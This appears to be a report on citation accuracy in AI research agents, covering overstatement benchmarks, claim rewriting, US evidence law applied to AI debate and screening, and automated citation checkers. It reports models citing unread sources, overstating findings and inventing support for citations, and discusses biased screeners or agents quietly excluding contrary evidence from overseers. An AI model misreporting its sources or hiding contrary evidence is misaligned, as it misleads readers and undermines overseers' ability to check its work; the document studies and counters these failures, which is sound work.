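| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open model) | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
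| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Some claims combined separate findings that nobody had tested together. Others extended a result beyond the experiment's conditions or said a question was settled. One claim, which scored 5, said that an innovation "fundamentally resolves" a problem that the cited papers show it only reduces. Asking which of two approaches is more promising seemed to make overstatement more likely, because the agent drops qualifications to justify its choice.

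The agents had often not read what they cited. On ResearcherBench, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and in about two-thirds of the reports each opened none. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which leave little room for a paper's limitations. To see whether reading would help, the researchers gave both models the full text of the documents, instructions to match claims to the evidence, or both:

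| Claims at 3 or above | Original | Instructions only | Documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

So a model's failure to read its sources explains only part of the problem. Even with the full text, a model overstates the findings unless someone tells it to be careful, and even a careful model can't report limitations that appear only in parts of the source it hasn't read.

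The ranking of the systems is more reliable than any single percentage, because the scores depend on the judge. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims on the same scale as GPT-5, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and came within one point on 96%. GPT-5 matched the first annotator exactly on 56% and within one point on 93%, so it agreed with a person about as well as another person did. But of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or above, the first annotator scored only 62% that high, so many of the flagged claims are debatable. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. It scored Gemini Deep Research 1.33 points higher than Luna on the 73 claims, while the first annotator scored it 0.75 higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried as alternative judges, scored more harshly but ranked the three systems in the sample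 in the same order.

In a separate test, Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revised their reports using the evidence from the two agents. Their scores on experts' grading criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without it. But the two agents read only the documents that a report cites, so a report that omits every contrary study can still score 1.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

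The scale also suggests how to repair a claim: make the smallest change that is enough. In steps:

1. Look for better evidence, first in the rest of the cited document and then elsewhere.
2. Complete the sentence "According to this source, ..." without looking at the claim. Include who was studied, what was measured, over what period and how certain the result is.
3. Compare the two versions. Krishna and colleagues mention a benchmark, ForceBench, that supplies a checklist: the relation between things (such as cause or association), certainty, scope, time and numerical precision.
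4. Change the element that differs. If the population is wrong, correct the population instead of adding "may".
5. Add contrary evidence that would change the reader's conclusion, and count repeated sources once.
6. Test the new claim against the passage, then check that any advice based on the old claim still follows.

The opioid sentence from earlier was: "Porter and Jick reported in 1980 that four of 11,882 hospital patients who received narcotics became addicted, so addiction may be rarer than doctors had feared, even in people who take these drugs for years." The letter supports only the first part, and that part needs the caveat that the four patients had no history of addiction. The rest needs other sources or has to go. It already contains "may", so more hedging won't save it. If the agent finds no study of long-term patients, an honest version is:

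In 1980, Porter and Jick reviewed the files of 11,882 hospital patients who had received narcotics and reported four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They did not report how long the patients took the drugs, so their letter does not show how common addiction is among people who take them for years.

If the report went on to advise doctors to prescribe these drugs for years, that advice now needs another source as well.

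### When hedging makes a claim useless

A writer can make almost any citation support a claim by weakening the claim enough. Porter and Jick's letter supports "Opioids may not always cause addiction", as would nearly any other study of opioids, but a doctor learns nothing from that sentence. The rewritten sentence is useful because it specifies which patients the figure covers and what evidence is missing, whereas "may" only weakens the claim.

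A good way to test a hedged claim is to ask what it rules out. "Addiction can occur" rules out only that addiction never occurs, while "Fewer than 1% of patients became addicted within five years" rules out enough that a single good study could refute it. If a hedged claim rules out nothing that matters to the reader's decision, the writer should say that the evidence does not settle the question, so that the reader at least knows to look elsewhere.

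Hedging can also understate good evidence. A writer citing a careful five-year study of outpatients should not write "it is possible that addiction is uncommon". The smoothing scale measures only overstatement, so it does not penalize this. In one of Singha Roy and colleagues' examples, a report on how AI systems can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks recommended soft protection of important parameters over freezing them permanently, and scored 4. The revised report listed both among several possible methods, and scored 1. The researchers consider the main message unchanged, but the revised report no longer recommends one method over the other. If the evidence favors one method under certain conditions, it would be better to recommend it for those conditions.

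## Deciding which evidence to exclude

Once every claim matches its evidence, the writer still has to choose which sources to show the reader. American courts presume that relevant evidence is admissible, meaning that the judge or jury deciding the facts may hear it, but much of the law of evidence consists of exceptions. A few protect other interests, such as a client's trust in a lawyer. Many others exclude relevant evidence because jurors might misjudge it or because it would take more of their attention than it is worth.

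People can be worse off with evidence they misjudge than with no evidence. In Lempert's example of an assault trial, the defendant's heroin addiction should double the odds of guilt, but jurors who underestimate how common addiction is will multiply the odds by twenty. Their odds will be ten times too high if the judge admits the addiction as evidence, but only half what they should be if the judge excludes it.

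The same arithmetic works for any source that readers overrate. If its true likelihood ratio is r and readers will treat it as m, leaving the source out makes their odds too low by a factor of r, and including it makes them too high by a factor of m/r. Leaving it out therefore does less harm when m is greater than r². For the addiction, r² is 4 and m is 20, so leaving it out does less harm. The five-year study of outpatients had an invented ratio of 8, so r² is 64, and a writer should keep it even if readers will treat the ratio as 20. The stronger the evidence is, the more readers can overrate it before including it does more harm than leaving it out.

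The time an overseer saves by excluding evidence is easy to estimate. Checking 60 citations at three minutes each takes three hours. If only eight are decisive, checking just those takes 24 minutes.

### Misleading and repetitive sources

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion, delay or needless repetition substantially outweigh its probative value. Because of the word "substantially", a judge should admit the evidence when the balance is close.

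The value of a piece of evidence depends partly on what else is available to prove the same point. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), Johnny Lynn Old Chief was on trial for possessing a gun as a convicted felon and offered to admit that he had a felony conviction. The prosecutor wanted to show the jury the record instead, which revealed an assault that had caused serious injury. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have excluded the details because they proved nothing relevant that the admission didn't, and they might have led jurors to convict Old Chief for being violent.

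*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a case about evidence that could confuse the jury. In *United States v. Peterson*, the court excluded a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message. Nobody had connected the demonstration to the messages in the case, and it would have cast doubt on every screenshot of a text.

A citation checker can apply Rule 403 by asking whether readers would probably give a source more weight than it deserves, for instance because it comes from a famous journal or reports on 11,882 patients, and whether the claim would have less support without it. If five articles all repeat Porter and Jick's figures, the checker can exclude four of them, but it should keep five independent trials because each adds evidence. Articles that a writer wants to credit, or that readers may want to follow up, can go in a reading list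 at the end, where readers won't mistake them for support.

### Incomplete quotations

A court can sometimes correct misleading evidence by admitting more evidence. Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can require the introduction of any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Suppose a prosecutor reads out "I shot him" from a letter that continues "because he came at me with a knife". The defense can have the jury hear the rest immediately instead of waiting for its own turn, when the first impression may be hard to correct. Since a 2023 amendment, it can do this even if the rest would otherwise be inadmissible hearsay.

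The rule lets someone read out only as much of the letter as is needed to correct the impression. A checker should likewise read the text around the quoted passage, and any section on limitations, for anything that would change how far the passage supports the claim. A writer might quote the conclusion of Porter and Jick's letter that addiction is rare but cut the words about patients with no history of addiction. The checker should put those words back beside the quotation. In a debate between AI systems, the opponent could be allowed to do the same, so that the missing words appear next to the quotation instead of three speeches later.

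### Second-hand reports

A witness who testifies "my neighbor told me the light was red" is giving hearsay if the testimony is offered to prove that the light was red. The neighbor may have seen badly, misremembered, lied or spoken unclearly, and the opposing lawyer can't cross-examine someone who isn't there. Courts therefore exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Many exceptions cover statements that people have good reason to make accurately, such as routine business records or what patients tell their doctors to get treatment. When one hearsay statement contains another, each needs its own exception.

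Nearly every citation would be hearsay in court, because the cited author isn't present to answer questions. A research agent that excluded all hearsay would have almost nothing to cite, but it can still pay attention to layers of hearsay, as courts do. If a review article reports a trial's result, the agent should find the trial and cite that. A writer who took the figure of 439 articles from *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* would also copy its error about long-term therapy, unless they checked Leung and colleagues' letter. A systematic review is the right source for its own analysis, such as a pooled error rate.

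The hearsay rule also doesn't apply when a statement matters for some reason other than its truth. For the same reason, Leung and colleagues could cite Porter and Jick's letter without relying on its conclusion. A checker needs to identify what a citation is for before it objects to a second-hand source.

Under a special exception for published research, American courts let a lawyer have a passage from a reliable journal article or textbook read to the jury, but only while an expert who relies on it or has to respond to it is on the stand. The jurors can't receive the publication as an exhibit. These limits lower the risk that jurors will misread a technical text on their own. An AI report can help its readers in a similar way by including a sentence on what a technical source measured and how that bears on the claim.

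### Original documents

Anyone who wants to prove what a document contains must normally produce the original, or a reliable copy such as a photocopy. People remember wording poorly, and the meaning of a contract or a will can depend on one word. Courts accept other evidence if the original has disappeared, unless the party that needs it lost or destroyed it in bad faith. They also accept a summary of records too bulky to examine in court, if the other side can inspect the records.

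For citations, the equivalent is to open the document and save the passage. Singha Roy and colleagues found that research agents often don't do this. A search snippet may quote the document exactly, but it doesn't show what the next paragraph says. If an agent can reach only the abstract, it should say so in the citation and claim only what the abstract supports. It should also record the date or version, since web pages change. The exception for summaries suits long reports. A table that condenses 40 studies is acceptable if the overseer can open each study and find the number used in the table.

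### Methods, fit and gaps

Jurors may find it hard to judge a scientist's reasoning, so courts examine expert testimony before admitting it. Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

The modern approach comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Lower courts had rejected the families' experts because their methods were not generally accepted in the field. The Supreme Court replaced that single test with a broader inquiry. Judges may ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method errs, and whether the field accepts it.

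*Daubert* also requires "fit", meaning that the testimony must help with the question in dispute. In the Court's example, an expert on the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there is scientific support for a link between the moon and behavior. Similarly, a citation can be excellent evidence for one claim but not fit the claim in the next sentence.

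*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) comes closest to an ordinary citation check. Robert Joiner, an electrician, had worked with fluid that contained industrial chemicals called PCBs. He had also smoked, and he developed lung cancer at 37. His experts testified that PCBs had contributed to it, and cited real studies on the right subject:

| What the experts cited | The gap |
|---|---|
| Tests on infant mice | The mice received massive doses by injection and developed a different kind of cancer |
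| Workers at an Italian factory that used PCBs | The researchers were unwilling to conclude that PCBs had caused the lung cancers |
| Workers at an American PCB plant | The increase in lung cancer deaths was not statistically significant |
| Workers at a Norwegian cable company | They had worked with mineral oil, and the study didn't mention PCBs |
| People in Japan exposed to PCBs | They had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens |

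The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", and need not accept an expert's word that the two connect. A model judge can make the same kind of table for any claim that rests on several studies, with one row for each study and its specific gap.

Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, pointed out that Joiner's experts had relied on the studies together. No single study was enough, but scientists do combine incomplete findings from animals and people, and Stevens thought this could be a sound method. A checker that rejects sources one row at a time could throw out a good cumulative case. After filling in the table, it should check whether the studies have different weaknesses, so that one study makes up for another, or all share the same weakness. For example, a hundred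 surveys of hospital patients would all lack data on outpatients.

### Where the rule on machine-generated evidence stands

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a witness runs a face-recognition program and reports the result without knowing how the program works. For such cases, Furman's committee drafted Rule 707, which would hold the program's output to the same reliability tests as expert testimony. The committee published it for comment in August 2025.

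The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. According to Furman, a few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union replied that AI output was already appearing without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some also worried that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without human experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360 reports in *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

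On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to study a revised draft instead of advancing the rule. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough. The revision would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

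The committee met again in Boston on October 15, 2026. The meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, where an OpenAI policy lawyer doubted that a scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would address deepfakes, but courts have seen few disputes about them. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced one (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). It is unclear what the committee decided about Rule 707 in Boston. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. For now, federal courts must rely on the existing rules.

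Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI statements. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, though the officer usually couldn't repeat a bystander's accusation. Treating AI statements as hearsay would exclude some and admit others under the existing exceptions. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule fits poorly, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

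That is truer of a face-recognition program than of a language model, which can answer questions. But Henselmans and colleagues' results suggest that a language model's answers may not describe how it reached its conclusion. A research agent should therefore not cite another model's answer as evidence for a fact, but should open the document the answer is based on and cite that.

The committee's draft note on Rule 707 lists questions a court should ask about an AI system, and the list is useful even if the rule never takes effect. An overseer can ask much the same about a model judge: whether it has been tested on claims like the ones it will judge or only on easier ones, whether it keeps records that let someone else reproduce its verdict, and whether people independent of its developer have evaluated it. Under the note, a system nobody can explain may still qualify if validation studies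 establish a low error rate.

### Borrowing the rules for AI debate

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has proposed using evidence law in AI safety by debate, a method in which AI systems argue for competing answers and a person decides which is right. O'Keefe reasons that courts have long experience with high-stakes debates in which a person makes the final decision about the facts. Parliaments and election campaigns also hold such debates, but they limit speakers less and put less weight on the truth. Over time, courts have learned which kinds of argument mislead people.

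O'Keefe suggests two ways to use the rules. Developers could train AI debaters not to make certain types of argument, or a mediator could remove arguments that break the rules before the judge sees them. For example, a debater could learn not to offer Porter and Jick's letter as proof about outpatients, or the mediator could remove the letter when a debater offers it. Training takes less work once it is complete, since nobody has to screen each debate. But screening leaves a list of what the mediator removed, which other people can check for mistakes. If training teaches a debater to avoid a good type of argument, people may not notice that it is missing.

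A reader asked O'Keefe why anyone should expect the rules to have become better at finding the truth. They might instead serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them could have been wrong about which evidence misleads. O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated goal, and that their content mostly fits it. The test for relevance is easy to pass, much as Bayes' theorem would suggest, and most of the exceptions make sense as corrections for flaws in people's reasoning. Other parts of the law serve most of the other aims. For example, time limits on lawsuits let disputes end, and the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects the innocent, although it also lets some guilty people be acquitted.

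O'Keefe conceded some exceptions. Lawyer-client privilege, for example, hides relevant evidence to protect the relationship between lawyer and client, so courts interpret it narrowly. Such rules are easy to leave out of an AI debate. O'Keefe's reply is less convincing on whether the rule-makers were right about what misleads people. A rule meant to help courts find the truth may not do so, and long use doesn't show that it works, because courts seldom find out which of their verdicts were wrong. But AI developers can test a rule by running debates on questions with known answers, with and without the rule, and comparing how often the judge is right.

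Another objection is that the rules were made for jurors, who are amateurs and may hear only one case in their lives. Judges who decide cases without a jury often apply the rules loosely, and a specialist overseer may likewise need less protection than a juror. But the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has argued that judges share many of jurors' weaknesses, so exclusion can help them too.

Model judges have their own weaknesses. Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 identified two papers as coming from the same trial but still counted them as independent. A horrifying photograph might affect a juror's verdict but not a model's. Developers should therefore base a debate's rules on the errors its judge makes in tests, and retest the rules when they replace the judge.

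### The case for free proof

In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), Jeremy Bentham argued that courts should hear all relevant evidence unless the delay, expense or distress of hearing it would outweigh its value. He didn't think evidence should be excluded for fear that it might mislead, since the court could hear what was wrong with it and allow for that. At the time, English courts refused to hear witnesses who had a financial interest in the result, including the parties themselves. Parliament abolished most of these bans in 1843 and 1851. Courts now hear interested witnesses, and the other side brings out the interest in cross-examination.

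An AI checker that rejects every study with industry funding would bring back the rule that Parliament gave up. Disclosing the funding and examining the methods is usually better.

The philosopher Larry Laudan later argued in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006) that many American rules of exclusion make wrong verdicts more likely, and that courts should generally trust jurors with relevant evidence. Given the r² calculation, Bentham and Laudan must believe that people seldom exaggerate evidence that badly, or that an opponent can correct them when they do. Neither assumption is safe when one busy person reads an AI report without hearing from an opponent. They are more plausible in a debate, where the other side has a motive to explain what is wrong with a source.

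Bentham's principle of free proof has an exception for delay and expense, which also allows a limit on surplus citations, such as a fourth copy of the same statistic.

### When the screener is wrong

Judges make mistakes about which evidence to admit. For example, if defendants testify, prosecutors may use some earlier convictions to suggest that they are untruthful. Furman reports that many courts have misapplied the test for admitting these convictions and allowed ones that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged. Higher courts seldom correct this, because defendants can appeal such a ruling only if they testified. Many courts also treated the requirements of Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, as matters for the jury to weigh, until a 2023 amendment stated the judge's duty more plainly.

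An AI screener could err in the same ways, and its mistakes would be harder to see than a debater's because the judge never learns what was excluded. A screener may also be biased. If it comes from the same developer as the debaters, it may miss the same problems they do. If it rejects weak sources more readily on one side, it can decide the debate without making an argument. A research agent could be biased in a simpler way, by finding fault only with the studies that contradict its conclusion.

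Several measures can partly guard against wrongful exclusions. The screener can judge each source without knowing which side offered it, unless the source gives that away. Either side can appeal to a second screener or a person. Developers can also slip known good sources into a debate and count how many the screener removes. A log open to the overseer should record the source, the claim, the rule and a one-sentence reason for every exclusion.

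### Warnings and lower weights

Courts have milder tools than exclusion. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury as the usual means of attacking weak but admissible evidence. The draft note on Rule 707 likewise suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. But LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter to Furman's committee, asks whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. If not, courts would have to rely mainly on the warning to jurors.

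Warnings don't always work on people. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined the results of experiments on mock jurors in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after a judge told jurors to ignore it. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why. Ignoring evidence completely is harder than giving it less weight, so these results may understate how well an ordinary caution works. Explanations also seem to help models, as the note about reprints did in Metales and colleagues' experiment.

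A checker can give a source less weight instead of excluding it, by labeling it a "similar case" or by counting five papers on one trial as little more than one paper. Models can follow such weighting instructions precisely, but that is a drawback when the instructions are wrong, as in Shao and colleagues' tests.

| Response | Main risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the source | Good evidence disappears and nobody notices | Sources that are invented, irrelevant or pure copies |
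| Keep it with a warning | The reader ignores the warning | Relevant sources that readers would otherwise overrate |
| Keep it at a lower weight | The weight is a guess | Several sources that share data or errors |

Porter and Jick's letter could receive any of these treatments. With its invented ratio of 1.06, r² is about 1.12. Readers who wrongly assume that the patients were long-term users at home might take the ratio to be 9.5, and for them leaving the letter out would be much better. If a warning that the letter concerns hospital patients brings their estimate down to 1.1, just below r², including it becomes slightly better than excluding it. That gain is too small to justify even a minute of an overseer's time, so most reports should leave the letter out. A report for doctors is different, because many of them will have seen the letter cited as proof that opioids are safe. If the report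 doesn't mention it, they may think that the writer overlooked good evidence, so the report should include a sentence on why the letter doesn't settle the question.

Contrary evidence needs a stricter rule. A research agent that finds a study against its conclusion should not be allowed to exclude the study as weak or repetitive on its own authority. It can attach a warning with its reason, then let the overseer or a checker with no stake in the conclusion decide whether to exclude the study.

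## Building an automated citation checker and measuring its errors

A person may need three minutes to check one citation, and research agents produce far too many for that. In data analyzed in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent cited 113 web addresses per question on average. Checking them by hand would take more than five hours. An automated checker can make the first pass in five steps:

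1. Pair each claim with its citations.
2. Fetch each cited document.
3. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, and quote the deciding words.
5. Combine the verdicts into scores for the whole report.

An error in an early step can look like a bad citation at the end, so the checker should keep a record of every step.

### Opening the source

A program can find citations without a language model, because footnotes and links follow fixed formats. Deciding which sentences a citation covers is harder, and the choice can change a report's score considerably.

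Next, the checker has to open the cited document, but some links don't work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* tested links from ten models and agents and found that 5% to 18% were dead, depending on the model. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date for 3% to 13% of the links tested, so those pages probably never existed. The other dead links led to real pages that had gone offline. An invented address is the agent's fault, but a page that has disappeared may have supported the claim when the agent read it.

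Many working pages also block automated requests. When three models answered questions from 32 fields, about 7% to 17% of their links were blocked this way, mostly by academic publishers. Nearly all of the blocked pages open in a browser, so a checker that counts them as failed citations penalizes agents for citing journals. It should record "could not check" instead.

Agents can also test their own links before they finish. With a link-checking tool, GPT-5.1 cut its share of broken links from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

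Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, take the text of cited pages from the log of what the agent retrieved instead of reopening the pages. The log holds the text as the agent saw it, even if the page has since changed, and it shows when the agent never retrieved a cited address. The method requires access to the log.

### Quoting the deciding words

Hirsch and colleagues find the relevant passage by having a language model copy out every part of the text that fully or partly supports the sentence. A program checks that each extract appears word for word in the source, and a further test checks whether the extracts together support the sentence. If either check fails, the model tries again with a note on what went wrong.

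*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives a good reason to insist on exact words. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. In one example, the claim was that statements must be analyzed in context, but the altered citation led to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and asserted that the page "explicitly says" something that appears nowhere on it. GPT-5 invented an explanation of this kind for about two-thirds of the altered page numbers it missed.

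A checker should require the model judge to copy out the words it based its verdict on, and then have an ordinary program search the page for them. If the words aren't there, the verdict shouldn't count. The program should ignore differences in spacing and hyphens, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF.

### Calculating precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support whose citations fully support them. A common way to calculate both comes from ALCE, the benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023).

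According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), ALCE measures recall by combining all the sources cited for a statement and checking whether the combined text supports it. It measures precision by testing each citation separately. A citation fails if it can't support the statement on its own and the other citations support the statement just as well without it.

Suppose a short answer makes four claims that need support. It cites Porter and Jick's letter and a history of OxyContin that gives 1995 as the year US regulators approved the drug but doesn't mention the letter:

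| Claim | Cited sources | Full support together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Jick found four cases of addiction among hospital patients with no history of it | Letter, history | Yes | Letter |
| The letter appeared before US regulators approved OxyContin | Letter, history | Yes | Both, since the claim needs both dates |
| Addiction is rare in people who take opioids for years | Letter | No | None |
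| Doctors prescribed more opioids in the 1990s | None | No | None |

Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

Suppose the writer adds four review articles to the first claim, all of which repeat Porter and Jick's figures. Each review supports the claim on its own, so ALCE's rule counts all four. Precision rises to seven out of nine, or 78%, although the answer is no better supported than before. The rule catches a surplus citation only if that citation doesn't support the claim by itself. A checker also has to trace each source to its original data in order to detect padding with copies.

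The rule can also reject useful citations. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that if two sources contain the same information, the rule may label both irrelevant. Suppose a writer states how old George Harrison was when an album came out, citing two pages for his date of birth and a third for the release date. Removing either of the first two pages leaves the claim supported, so the rule rejects both, even though the claim needs one of them.

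ALCE's automatic scores matched human judgments on 85.1% of the items for recall and 77.6% for precision. About a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant were mislabeled because its entailment model couldn't detect partial support.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran a checking pipeline on reports that 14 models wrote in answer to 130 research queries. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A model judge decided the last two. These are some of the results:

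| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked more than 94% of the time and led to relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. An overseer who clicked on a few links would usually reach a page on the right subject and might not check whether it supported the claim. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

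Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model combining many pages mixes up which page contained what. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) found a similar pattern in answers to 500 medical questions. With three or five retrieved abstracts, only 27% to 41% of citations supported their sentences, and the share fell further as the number of abstracts rose to 15. Supplying the right documents improved the answers but barely improved the citations, so poor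 searching can't be the main cause.

Some of Onweller and colleagues' choices probably lower the scores. Their parser applies each citation to its own sentence and to any uncited sentences just before it. Writers often intend this when they put a single footnote at the end of a paragraph. But the earlier sentences may contain common knowledge or the agent's own reasoning, and the pipeline has no step that excludes sentences that need no source. If a footnote supports only the last of three sentences, it scores one out of three. Since sentences in a paragraph usually share a topic, this rule could lower support without lowering relevance. It could also explain part of the fall in scores with more tool calls, if longer reports leave more sentences uncited.

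The pipeline also judges each citation separately, so if two sources support a claim only in combination, both fail. It gives a claim a score of 0 whether the source contradicts it, the source doesn't mention it, or the judge is uncertain. A writer should correct a contradicted claim, find another source for one that the source doesn't mention, and recheck one that the judge is uncertain about.

Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and they don't report how often they agreed with it. Even if they had agreed with 90 out of 100, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The study is therefore good evidence that a working link can lead to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

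### Why another benchmark reports 90%

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reported much higher citation accuracy, with 90.2% for Perplexity's deep research agent and 81.4% for Google's. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from this benchmark, so different questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

*DeepResearch Bench* tested finished commercial products, while Onweller and colleagues connected each model to their own search agent. The two studies also used different judges, and some model judges are more lenient than others. *DeepResearch Bench* used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model, both to pair statements with links and to decide whether the pages supported them.

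The scores also measure different things. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines the benchmark's "citation accuracy" as the percentage of citations that are correctly supported. That is a form of precision, so a claim with no citation doesn't lower it. In Onweller and colleagues' study, however, an uncited sentence can fail because of the next citation. The choice of measure matters even when the reports and the judge are the same. Hirsch and colleagues found that AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, had a citation precision of 87.6% but a recall of 64.5%.

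*DeepResearch Bench* also reports "effective citations", the average number of supported citations per task. Google's agent averaged 111 and Perplexity's averaged 31. Combined with the accuracy figures, these numbers imply an average of about 25 unsupported citations per report from Google's agent and three or four from Perplexity's. Counting only supported citations rewards an agent for citing more and does not penalize it for unsupported citations.

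### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Many research systems are teams of agents. In the three open-source systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Suppose a searcher correctly copies Porter and Jick's conclusion about hospital patients, but a researcher writes the note "addiction is rare in people who take opioids". If the orchestrator repeats the note with its citation, the report will contain an error that the researcher introduced.

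To trace such errors, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output only with what that agent received. They begin with a faulty sentence in the report and test the orchestrator. If its sentence follows from its input and keeps the necessary citations, they test the agent that supplied the input, and so on until they find an error or reach the original web page. They distinguish four types of error:

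| Error | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its input doesn't fully support |
| Uncited input reliance | Relied on input that had no citation |
| Uncited output | Used cited input but gave no citation |
| Insufficient citations | Gave some of the necessary citations but not all |

In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and about 70% of its errors were citation mistakes rather than hallucinations. But the researcher made errors more often, in 70.8% of its sampled sentences compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Not everything a researcher writes reaches the report. The method also stops at the first error it finds when tracing back from the report, so if both agents made a mistake, it attributes the error to the orchestrator. In TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, 95% of final errors were hallucinations.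 Often the orchestrator had attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

Extracts that AI-Q's searcher copied from single pages were wrong only 3.8% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator these extracts instead of the researcher's notes. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by a similar amount. Both gains in recall are uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of three or four points.

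The tracing method also makes mistakes. Its label matched the one people agreed on for 76% of 50 sentences. That is accurate enough to show developers which stage needs work, but not to determine which stage was at fault for a particular sentence.

### How far model judges agree with people

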